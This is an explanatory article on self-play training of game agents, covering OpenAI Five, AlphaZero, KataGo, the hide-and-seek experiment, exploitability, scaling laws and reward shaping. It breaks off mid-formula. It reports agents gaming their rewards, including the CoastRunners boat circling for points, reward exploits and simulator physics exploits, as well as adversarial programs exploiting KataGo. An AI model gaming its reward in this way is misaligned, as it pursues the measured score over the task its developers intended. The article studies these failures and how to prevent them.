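# Controlling what self-play game agents learn: training data, rewards and evaluation

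## How self-play works and what counts as an unintended strategy

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against current or past copies of itself. Researchers have used it for backgammon, chess, Go, poker and various video games, and in several of these the resulting programs beat the best human players. Much of its appeal is that it needs no human teacher. The developer supplies the rules and a way of scoring the results, and the program's opponents get stronger as it does.

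This also makes the outcome hard to control. Nobody shows the program how people play, so what it learns depends on what earns reward and on the situations and opponents it encounters in training. These programs often develop strategies their developers did not foresee. Some of these strategies are very good, while others work only in training. Some programs also finish training with a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

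### One training cycle

OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, has all the usual parts of a self-play system. Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five's policy as a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes in the history of observations and outputs a probability for each available action. Five copies of it control the five heroes. The network acts on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute match involves about 20,000 decisions. An *episode* is one match from start to finish.

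Developers specify what they want the agent to do through the *reward*, a number that the training system computes from what happens in the game. In OpenAI Five, each hero gets 5 for a win, loses 1 for dying, and gets 0.006 for every unit of gold it gains, among some twenty other items. Developers call a reward that counts intermediate results, such as deaths and gold, a *shaped reward*. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this objective as the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run, which increased the delay at which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one from 46 seconds to five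 minutes.

Training then repeats a cycle. Many machines play games in parallel, with the policy on both sides, and the system scores what each hero did. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. After every 32 adjustments, the system sends a new version to the game machines, so the opponent improves along with the agent. The machines send in their data after about thirty seconds of play, before the match ends, so the policy can change in the middle of a game. In four games out of five, the latest version plays against itself. In the rest, it plays against an older *checkpoint*, a copy saved earlier in training.

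Self-play programs differ in when they replace the opponent. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, generated its games with the best player so far, and a new player had to beat that player by a margin of 55% to replace it. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, had no such test and always used the latest network.

### Agents that search and agents that do not

OpenAI Five takes the actions its network outputs, as did the earlier one-against-one bot. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), that bot used neither tree search nor imitation of human play. Strong chess and Go programs, by contrast, look ahead before they move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classical design as a search function that tries out continuations and an evaluation function that gives each position a numerical score.

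AlphaZero gets its evaluation from a neural network. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, the network takes in a position and puts out a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then runs many simulated continuations. It favours moves that look likely to the network, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. From the number of times it went down each branch it forms a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero picks the moves of both sides this way, and at the end the rules give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training changes the parameters θ so as to reduce

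l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's predicted result is far from the actual one. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. In effect, the network learns to predict the search's output without searching, and the next round of search starts from a better prediction.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a Go program that follows the same scheme with far less computation. The usual measure of such a program's search effort is its number of *visits*, the positions it examines before each move.

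Search can correct the network's bad first guess during play, whereas an error in OpenAI Five stays until more training removes it. But the same network scores the positions at the end of the look-ahead, so a misjudgement that extends to those positions can survive the search. Plaat also points out that Monte Carlo search deliberately leaves out some moves. Older chess programs covered every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack.

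### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Judging how good a self-play agent is requires a measure that does not depend on which opponents it happened to face. Game theory has such a measure, which rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row; the other player gets the same number with the sign reversed, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

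| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to a player who always chooses rock, and it scores 1 point a round. If the player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response, but it scores only ½ − ¼ = ¼ a round. Rock scores −¼ + ¼ = 0, and scissors scores −½ + ¼ = −¼.

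A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Every strategy earns 0 on average against this one, so neither player can gain by switching.

*Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy than against equilibrium play. It is 1 for always choosing rock, ¼ for the lopsided mixture and 0 for equal thirds. For a pair of strategies, *Student of Games* (2021) averages the two best-response payoffs, while *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds them, so published figures can differ by a factor of two for the same play. Under either convention, exploitability is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium.

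In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability and does not lose on average to any opponent, provided the game is fair or the players swap sides. But it may also fail to take advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability scores 0 on average even against someone who always chooses rock. A developer who wants to beat weak players by as much as possible needs a different strategy and has to accept some exploitability.

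### Why self-play should reach an equilibrium, and what gets in the way

The theoretical case for self-play goes back to *fictitious play*, a procedure from 1951. In each round, both players choose the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if both start with rock, they switch to paper and keep playing it until it makes up so much of the record that scissors becomes the better response. Later they return to rock. The players keep switching because, as *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) observes, a best response is normally a single move while the equilibrium is a mixture, so the moves generally cannot settle. Over time, though, each move's share of the record approaches one third. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates Robinson's general theorem from 1951 that in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table, the exploitability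 of the average strategies goes to zero.

So a training process that always found the true best response to its whole history, and averaged the resulting strategies, would end up with a strategy that no opponent could exploit. Real training falls short of this in several ways.

The convergence theorem for self-play describes a limit, but actual training stops after a finite number of games. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions (cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), and no amount of computing can visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

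The agent's own play determines which small part of the game it sees, and this is probably the more serious problem. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, trained a standard learning algorithm, DQN, by self-play on a small poker game called Leduc. DQN settles on a single best action in each situation, and poker rewards randomising, so high exploitability was to be expected. But the average of its strategies over time did not approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver's explanation is that DQN generated all its experience with its current strategy, so it kept seeing the same narrow range of situations. Their own method, which drew its games mostly from a slowly changing average strategy, did approach an equilibrium.

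The theorem also assumes exact best responses and exact averages, which networks only approximate. When Heinrich and Silver added random errors to the best-response step of an otherwise exact method, results got worse as the errors grew, but play kept improving at every error level they tried. At least in a small poker game, approximation seems to slow progress more than prevent it.

Finally, most large systems do not keep an average of past strategies. AlphaZero trained against its latest network, and Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five resembles fictitious play but uses the latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that answers only the latest opponent cycles forever and is fully exploitable at every step. But Heinrich and Silver note that answering only the latest strategy leads to an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games where both sides see everything, such as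 chess and Go, if each answer is exact. This isn't guaranteed when information is hidden, as in poker or Dota 2. The missing average is therefore a less likely cause of any weaknesses KataGo has than narrow experience and an imperfect network.

Much of the argument no longer holds when there are more than two players or the payoff is not zero-sum. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a set-up in which one agent sets programming problems and another solves them. It shows that a clever enough setter can maximise its own reward with strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

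*EMAgnet* (2026) compared several self-play methods on three games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Exploitability is how badly an agent does against the worst possible opponent, and all the methods reached a low level of it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent that held the top of an online strategy game's public ladder for two months, with no human demonstrations and no shaped reward. A ladder position reflects results only against the opponents the agent happened to face, so it doesn't measure exploitability. In Go, Wang and colleagues showed that a superhuman agent can still be highly exploitable. They trained programs that lost to amateurs but beat KataGo, running at superhuman settings, more than 97% of the time. They also expect self-play to have found and fixed most weaknesses that are easy to discover,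 leaving those that a copy of the agent is unlikely to find.

### Four things called exploits

An *unintended strategy* is learned behaviour that raises the reward or win rate but that the developers did not foresee or do not want. Many such strategies are welcome. OpenAI found that its agents benefited from giving early gold to support heroes, who usually get little of it. Another model learned to delay its own side's computer-controlled troops, a standard human technique, with no reward for doing so. Baiting, in which an agent accepts an apparent loss to draw the opponent into a mistake, can also be sound play.

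The trouble is with the word "exploit", which people use for four different things.

One unintended strategy is the *reward exploit*, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Two Dota 2 teams that peacefully gathered gold would both score well while neither got closer to winning. To prevent such "positive-sum situations", OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's own. Self-play is especially vulnerable to such exploits because the same policy controls both sides and an arrangement that rewards one also rewards the other. Developers almost never want to keep a reward exploit.

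An agent may also use a simulator bug. For example, a racing agent might find an angle at which its car passes through a barrier. If the fault exists only in the training copy of the game, the trick is worthless and the developer should repair the simulator. If the released game has the same fault and human players use it in competition, keeping the trick is defensible. Bugs can be hard to tell apart from rules. One of the programs that Wang and colleagues trained gets KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while a few stray stones still cancel KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules KataGo trained under count them, so the win doesn't depend on a bug, even though it looks odd.

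The same program illustrates a third meaning, which is exploiting a quirk of the training opponent. It trained only against KataGo, and its trick works on KataGo but fails against human amateurs. This is a defect in an agent meant to play any opponent, but it is what the developer wants if the agent will face that opponent in use or if its job is to find that opponent's weak points. Researchers call an agent with that job an *adversary* and the agent it trains against the *victim*.

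For KataGo, the early pass is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in an agent's play that an opponent can reliably exploit. Another is its tendency to let large ring-shaped groups of its stones be captured, which human experts can exploit without a computer's help. A vulnerability brings the agent no reward, but it persists because nothing in training penalized it, and the reward curve doesn't show it. No developer wants a vulnerability for its own sake, though some will accept one if fixing it would weaken the agent's play too much elsewhere.

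## What can be predicted before training, and what cannot

Developers can often use small training runs to estimate how strong a larger agent will be. They have had much less success predicting how it will play, partly because very different ways of playing can win equally often, and a forecast of strength only covers how often the agent wins.

### Forecasting strength

Researchers usually express a game agent's strength as a rating. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. OpenAI rated its Dota 2 agents with a similar system, TrueSkill. Random play scored 0, and an agent rated about 8.3 points above its opponent would win roughly 80% of games.

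In early June 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot beat a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players, and on 11 August it beat a former world champion. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) charts the bot's rating over time and calls the trend "surprisingly linear". This is weaker evidence of predictable progress than it looks, because the chart follows the best bot the team had at each date, and OpenAI credits the gains to new input features, better algorithms and larger scale. The chart therefore mostly records how fast engineers improved the system. A trend that looks linear in hindsight also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted in March how the bot would improve.

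Repeating a run with nothing changed is a more direct test. Berner and colleagues ran a small version of OpenAI Five four times and found that the runs tended to differ by about 2 TrueSkill points, which would give the better agent a win rate of only about 58%. But these runs covered about a week of early training and used batches an eighth the size of those in OpenAI's last full-scale run. Full-scale runs were too expensive to repeat this way. Not every small run was this consistent. One agent that trained with only five heroes lagged far behind for its first 4,000 versions, probably because of an instability that OpenAI didn't investigate.

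A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many small runs, that relates performance to a resource such as network size or computation. Developers can use it to forecast a run that nobody has done yet. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, so an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Perfect play took seven times as much computation for each step up in board size. A curve fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as Jones added more small boards to the fit.

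Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of regularity in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained each configuration six times from different random starting points. When computation was plentiful, the expected score of agent A against agent B depended on the ratio of their network sizes, N:

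E = 1 / (1 + (N_B / N_A)^α)

The exponent α was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent would therefore score about 1 / (1 + 0.54) ≈ 0.65. The same formula, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, works for training computation if each network has the best size for its budget. The trend broke only when agents came close to perfect play. For Hex, though, Neumann and Gros calculate a computation exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data, and they don't know why it is so much higher. Because the exponent can differ this much between games, a developer with a new game has to fit the curve again.

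Scaling laws can also fail abruptly. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents of increasing size on Checkers and the seed-capturing game Oware. Strength rose with network size as usual, then fell past a certain size. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings became stronger.

The proposed explanation is based on how often each position comes up in training. Most board games branch out, so any particular late position is rare. Games of Checkers and Oware converge on a fairly small set of endings, so those positions come up very often. AlphaZero agents learn frequent positions best, and the largest networks improved on the endings while getting worse at early positions, which matter more. A developer could look for this pattern in the games of small agents before training a large one, although two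 board games are weak evidence for a general rule.

Even an accurate rating forecast may not show which opponents an agent will beat. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Jones points out that this assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. It also fails for KataGo, which lost to programs that amateurs can beat.

No one can tell an agent's strategy from its rating either. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when an agent discovered a key idea, but the Hex curves were smooth. That may be specific to Hex. Still, the two-in-three win rate matches a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. Perhaps more computation gives an agent more strategies to choose from, in which case its strength would grow smoothly whichever ones it found. Jones treats the match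 as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

### Hide-and-seek, stage by stage

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how hard it is to foresee strategies even in a simple game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game with one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, hiders get 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. Seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and nobody gets a reward. No reward depends on touching boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both.

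| Stage | New strategy | Episodes since the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to the forts | About 380 million |
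| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | After stage 5 |

These counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues separately measured training speed and found that the agents took 132 million episodes to reach stage 4.

Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no way into the fort with the ramps locked far away. Some 270 million episodes later, the seekers found a way in, which the researchers called box surfing. A seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. When the seeker then moves, the box slides along underneath, so the seeker can ride it to the fort. This works because agents move by applying a force to themselves, which they can do even when they aren't touching the ground. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders used boxes as a shield while fleeing the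 play area.

Watching the run would not have helped much. At 300 million episodes, no new stage had appeared for about 190 million episodes, so a developer could reasonably have decided that training was finished. The reward was not a reliable sign either, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to counter box surfing. This was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

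How far the agents got also depended on settings with no obvious connection to strategy. They went through only four stages when there were no walls. With no walls and only one agent on each side, they stopped at two, and the hiders carried boxes around as shields. Training normally used batches of 64,000 chunks of experience, and it never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000.

Baker and colleagues tried several variants of the game and predicted the results with mixed success. In one, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while hidden, and they built forts around the food as intended. In another, the food kept reappearing at new places inside a central square. The hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square when it was a fifth as wide as the play area, but when it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

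The biggest surprise came in a game where seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders had to stop them. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort covering as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the phase when seekers can't move, and walled them in with boxes. The same strategy came back with small variations when the team changed the penalty for hiders near the walls, although it took half as long to appear in one version and twice as long in another. The best way to predict how an agent will play may be to look at how another agent played in almost the same set-up. Even that can mislead, since a slightly larger food square changed the outcome.

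### Why strategies are hard to foresee

Prediction is difficult partly because the agents keep changing the problem for each other. In hide-and-seek, a ramp is of little use to a seeker until hiders build forts, and locking ramps away is pointless until seekers use them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes each agent's environment as changing throughout training, because that environment includes the other agents. To predict the last strategy in a sequence, a developer has to predict the earlier ones too. A developer with an 80% chance of guessing each next step in hide-and-seek would get all five steps after the first stage right only about a third of the time.

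The reward may also not determine which strategy an agent learns. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same average result, but there can be many equilibria. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a red rock and a grey rock that worked identically. A player who chose rock, paper and scissors equally often could use the two rocks in any proportion and remain unexploitable. We could predict the player's average score exactly, but not which rock the player would favour.

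Something similar happens with shaped rewards. While debugging OpenAI Five, a team member found that setting 128 of its learned parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of games against the unchanged one. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward was about the same for both agents. If the reward can't distinguish two agents with different win rates, it is unlikely to determine finer details of how an agent plays.

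Chance matters most for strategies that pay off only after a long and specific series of actions. If a strategy takes ten choices in a row, and the agent makes each by chance one time in ten, it will complete the strategy about once in ten billion attempts. Meanwhile, it may settle into an easier strategy. At one stage, OpenAI Five's heroes habitually moved as a group of five along a single path, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources on the rest of the map. OpenAI also worried that its agents would learn early to avoid Roshan, a powerful creature, and would still avoid it when they were strong enough to beat it. It therefore made Roshan weaker in some training games.

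Large-scale training probably reduces the role of chance. Baker and colleagues describe the sequence of strategies in hide-and-seek as fairly robust as long as they randomised the environment, and they plotted three independent runs. At that scale, chance may affect when a strategy appears more than whether it appears. Three runs are too few to rule out a rarer strategy that appeared in none of them.

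### The order of changes and the Divine Rapier

An agent's training history can also affect the result. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its developers added items and observations and Dota 2 itself changed. Rather than start again each time, the team adapted the existing network so that it kept its skill, a technique they called surgery and used more than twenty times.

In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, using the final game version and network from the start. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original agent, OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower skill. The original agent's training history had therefore affected its strength as well as its strategy. A scaling law fitted to small runs without mid-training changes would not have accounted for this effect.

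The reward and TrueSkill rating of Rerun's agents fell as they began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops to the ground when its owner dies, where a teammate or an enemy can pick it up. When the team repeated the experiment with the item banned, the rating kept rising. The original OpenAI Five had learned with the Rapier available from November 2018 without any such decline.

Berner and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to a setting called *team spirit*, which controls how much of each hero's reward comes from the team's results instead of its own. In the original run, they raised team spirit to its maximum of 1 before adding the Rapier. Rerun had the Rapier from the start, when team spirit was 0.3, and the setting never rose above 0.8. Training depends on estimating future reward reliably, and an item that can change hands could make rewards vary more. Presumably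 this variation matters less when teammates share all their rewards, because a teammate's gain then offsets a hero's loss.

This is only a hypothesis, and other differences between the runs could explain the result equally well. The original agent got the Rapier after it had trained for five months and beaten a professional team, while Rerun's agents had the item when they were still beginners. The two runs also used different batch sizes and gave different weight to distant rewards. To find the cause, OpenAI would have had to train agents that differed only in team spirit, and others that differed only in when they got the item.

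A better understood case involves buyback, which lets a player pay gold to return from death immediately. A hand-written script originally decided when to buy back. When the developers switched this decision to the agent all at once, the agent made it worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its skill dropped sharply. To avoid this, the team introduced such changes in a slowly growing share of training games.

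### Are surprises just poor specification?

One could object that none of this was really unpredictable, and that the developers simply wrote the game or the reward carelessly. Hide-and-seek supports this view, because the stage that Baker and colleagues failed to foresee depended on a movement rule whose consequences nobody had thought through. If agents could push only while standing on the ground, there would have been no box surfing and no need to defend against it. A careful reader of the code could have found the flaw before training.

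Other surprises are harder to explain this way. In 2017, a professional player noticed that OpenAI's bot had learned to cast a certain attack from outside the enemy's vision, which prevents the enemy from gaining a charge on an item called the magic wand. OpenAI hadn't known about this rule. The reward and the game were both sound, and the strategy was good play. In Go, the rules are exact and nobody disputes what counts as winning, but KataGo still had weaknesses that its training never exposed.

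The Rapier case is more ambiguous. If the team-spirit hypothesis is right, a reward setting caused the problem, which could be called poor specification. But the specification would then have to include every setting and the date of every change, and the only known way to find out what behavior these produce is to train the agent. Bugs and loopholes are worth checking for because better specification would prevent the surprises they cause, but a developer still could not use it to predict which legitimate strategies the agent will find, or in what order.

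### Recent work on emergent behaviour

Several works from 2025 deal with behaviour that nobody designed, but they help more with detecting it than with forecasting it. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), some researchers name a behaviour in advance and then measure whether it is present. This works only for behaviour that someone has thought of, and nobody had thought of box surfing. Others look for patterns that exist in a group of agents but not in its individual members, which requires a group to observe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also calls exploratory studies of many state-of-the-art systems in realistic settings highly challenging.

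*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), on the security of multi-agent AI systems, recommends letting agents interact in long simulations and logging everything, for instance watching for odd behavior over 100 steps. This may catch habits the agents already have, but it can't reveal what further training would produce. In hide-and-seek, such new behavior took hundreds of millions of episodes to emerge.

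Researchers can also look inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed a single agent as it learned to solve puzzle levels. Every million training steps for the first 50 million, it used small classifiers called probes to test whether concepts related to planning could be read from the network's internal state. These concepts became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra steps to think. A probe could therefore confirm that an ability has appeared, but this experiment gives no reason to expect advance warning. The experiment also had no opponents, so it lacked the moves and countermoves that make self-play hard to predict.

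*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that agents should do some forecasting themselves, updating their policies on predictions of how the other agents will change as well as on past experience. This might make training more stable, but such agents can still settle on different equilibria, so the developer would not get a single forecast of how they will play.

### What to write down before a run

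Before training, a developer can still forecast the agent's strength as a range, fitted to small runs repeated from several random starting points. The developer should also record what would lead them to abandon the forecast, such as finding that the largest of the small agents is no stronger than the next largest.

It makes sense to list the strategies that the team expects or fears and to choose a measurement for each. Baker and colleagues logged how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase. Ramp defence is easy to recognise in these figures because the hiders lock more ramps before the seekers can move. Box surfing only slightly increased box movement, and the total distance doesn't show where a box went or who was standing on it. Someone should also watch games at regular intervals, including long after the curves have flattened.

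The record should also include assumptions about the game, worded so that a short script can test them. For hide-and-seek, a useful one would have been "An agent can't move a box while standing on it", which a test would have shown to be false before training.

Finally, the developer should write down the planned order of changes, the settings in force at each one, and how large a drop in rating will trigger a return to the previous version. Berner and colleagues did something similar when they phased in new features. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. In the case of the Divine Rapier, a side-by-side record of the original run and Rerun would have shown at once that Rerun's agents were getting the item much earlier and with a lower team-spirit setting. Those differences are the obvious places to start looking for a cause, although the record would not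 have been enough to predict the trouble.

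## Choosing what to reward

The simplest reward for a game is its result, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero learned chess and Go using only this reward. But the result arrives only once per game. A Dota 2 match involves about 20,000 decisions, and a defeat gives very little information about which of them were mistakes. Researchers use the term *credit assignment* for the task of working out which actions deserve the credit or blame.

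Shaped reward makes learning easier by rewarding progress along the way. Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is a racing agent from Sony AI that beat four of the best players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. According to *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), GT Sophy earned reward for moving quickly along the track and penalties for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. It could get round the track after a few hours of training, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the comparison data. If it had been rewarded only for winning races, it would probably have learned nothing until it could finish one.

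The risk is that an agent learns to collect the intermediate rewards and neglects the result.

### Shaping that can't pay for going in circles

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of reward shaping that rules this out. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) explains their result with a simplified bicycle.

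Imagine four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each move between positions costs 1, and reaching the goal pays 100. A developer who wants faster learning might add a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell instead give each position s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough estimate of how promising it is. The shaped reward for moving from s to s′ is then

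F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, here 1. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3.

| | No shaping | Simple bonus | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| From the first position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

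With the simple bonus, the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so finishing is never worthwhile. With potentials, it loses 2 on the same trip, as it did without shaping.

This works for loops of any length. When we add up the discounted shaped rewards over n moves, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In a loop, sₙ and s₀ are the same position, so without discounting the total is zero. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps going, and the rest depends only on where it started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every strategy's total, so it doesn't change which strategy is best. The sum doesn't depend on the opponent's actions either, so best responses and equilibria in a self-play game also stay the same.

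In games, this requires the potential to be zero at every ending. If a chess program's potential were its material advantage, even at the end of the game, the program would earn extra reward for finishing with more pieces. It might then choose a draw with many pieces over a risky attempt to win. The bicycle example can use a potential of 9 at the goal only because it has a single ending and no discounting.

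The theorem also doesn't specify which potential will speed up learning. Klassen notes that using the true value of each position as the potential would make learning easy, but a developer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. In practice, the developer has to use a rough estimate. For example, on a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time, one potential tested was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

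### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and time its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

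DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based. The agent gains reward for hitting a target and loses none for returning to the same spot, so every lap of the lagoon adds to its total. With a potential based on distance along the course, the agent would have lost on one half of the circle what it gained on the other.

Better shaping alone wouldn't have been enough. Potential-based shaping preserves the best strategy for the underlying reward, and this game rewarded hitting targets rather than making progress round the course. Removing the target rewards might have left no reward at all, so the developer would have had to add one for finishing. Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to complete the course. They also think a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the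 circling.

### OpenAI Five's reward table

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI designed their Dota 2 reward at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply to their reward.

Some reward items work much like potentials. For example, a hero loses reward when it loses health and earns it back by healing. The scale is curved, so a hero loses about 0.56 reward going from full health to half, and about 1.44 going from half to death. Gold works differently, because a hero that loses gold keeps the reward it got for gaining it.

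A few of the larger items show how the values change during a match. A barracks is a building whose loss strengthens the other side's computer-controlled troops, and the Aegis is an object that revives its holder once.

| Event | Who receives the reward | Listed value | After 20 minutes | After 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Every hero on the team | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | Every hero on the team | 6 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
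| Gaining the Aegis | Every hero on the team | 5 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| Dying | That hero | −1 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for the result by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played, to keep training from concentrating on the late game and neglecting the opening. Heroes become so much stronger during a match that the late game would otherwise produce far larger rewards. The factor also makes a barracks worth less than a win, despite its higher listed value, after about three and a half minutes, long before a team could normally destroy one. At 40 minutes a barracks is worth 6 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.78.

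Discounting has the opposite effect, because the win usually lies further in the future. With the five-minute half-life that OpenAI used in 2018, a certain win ten minutes away is worth 1.25 now, while destroying a barracks 20 minutes into the game gives a reward of 2.16 immediately. The agent could in principle prefer the barracks to the win, but this rarely matters because destroying barracks usually helps a team win.

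Some of the reward values prevent double counting. Killing an enemy hero carries a reward of −0.6 because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which both earn reward themselves. The table also included a penalty for heroes that left their assigned part of the map.

Subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's own makes the two teams' totals cancel out. Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, which is worth a reward of 3. Each of the five enemies loses 3/5 = 0.6, so one team gains 3 and the other loses 3. The table needs no penalty for losing because the 5 that each winner receives becomes −5 for each loser. The subtraction also removes the reward for a truce. A dominant team could still gain by dragging out the match to collect more reward, but the time factor makes that less worthwhile.

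Finally, the *team spirit* setting, τ, determines how much the heroes share:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

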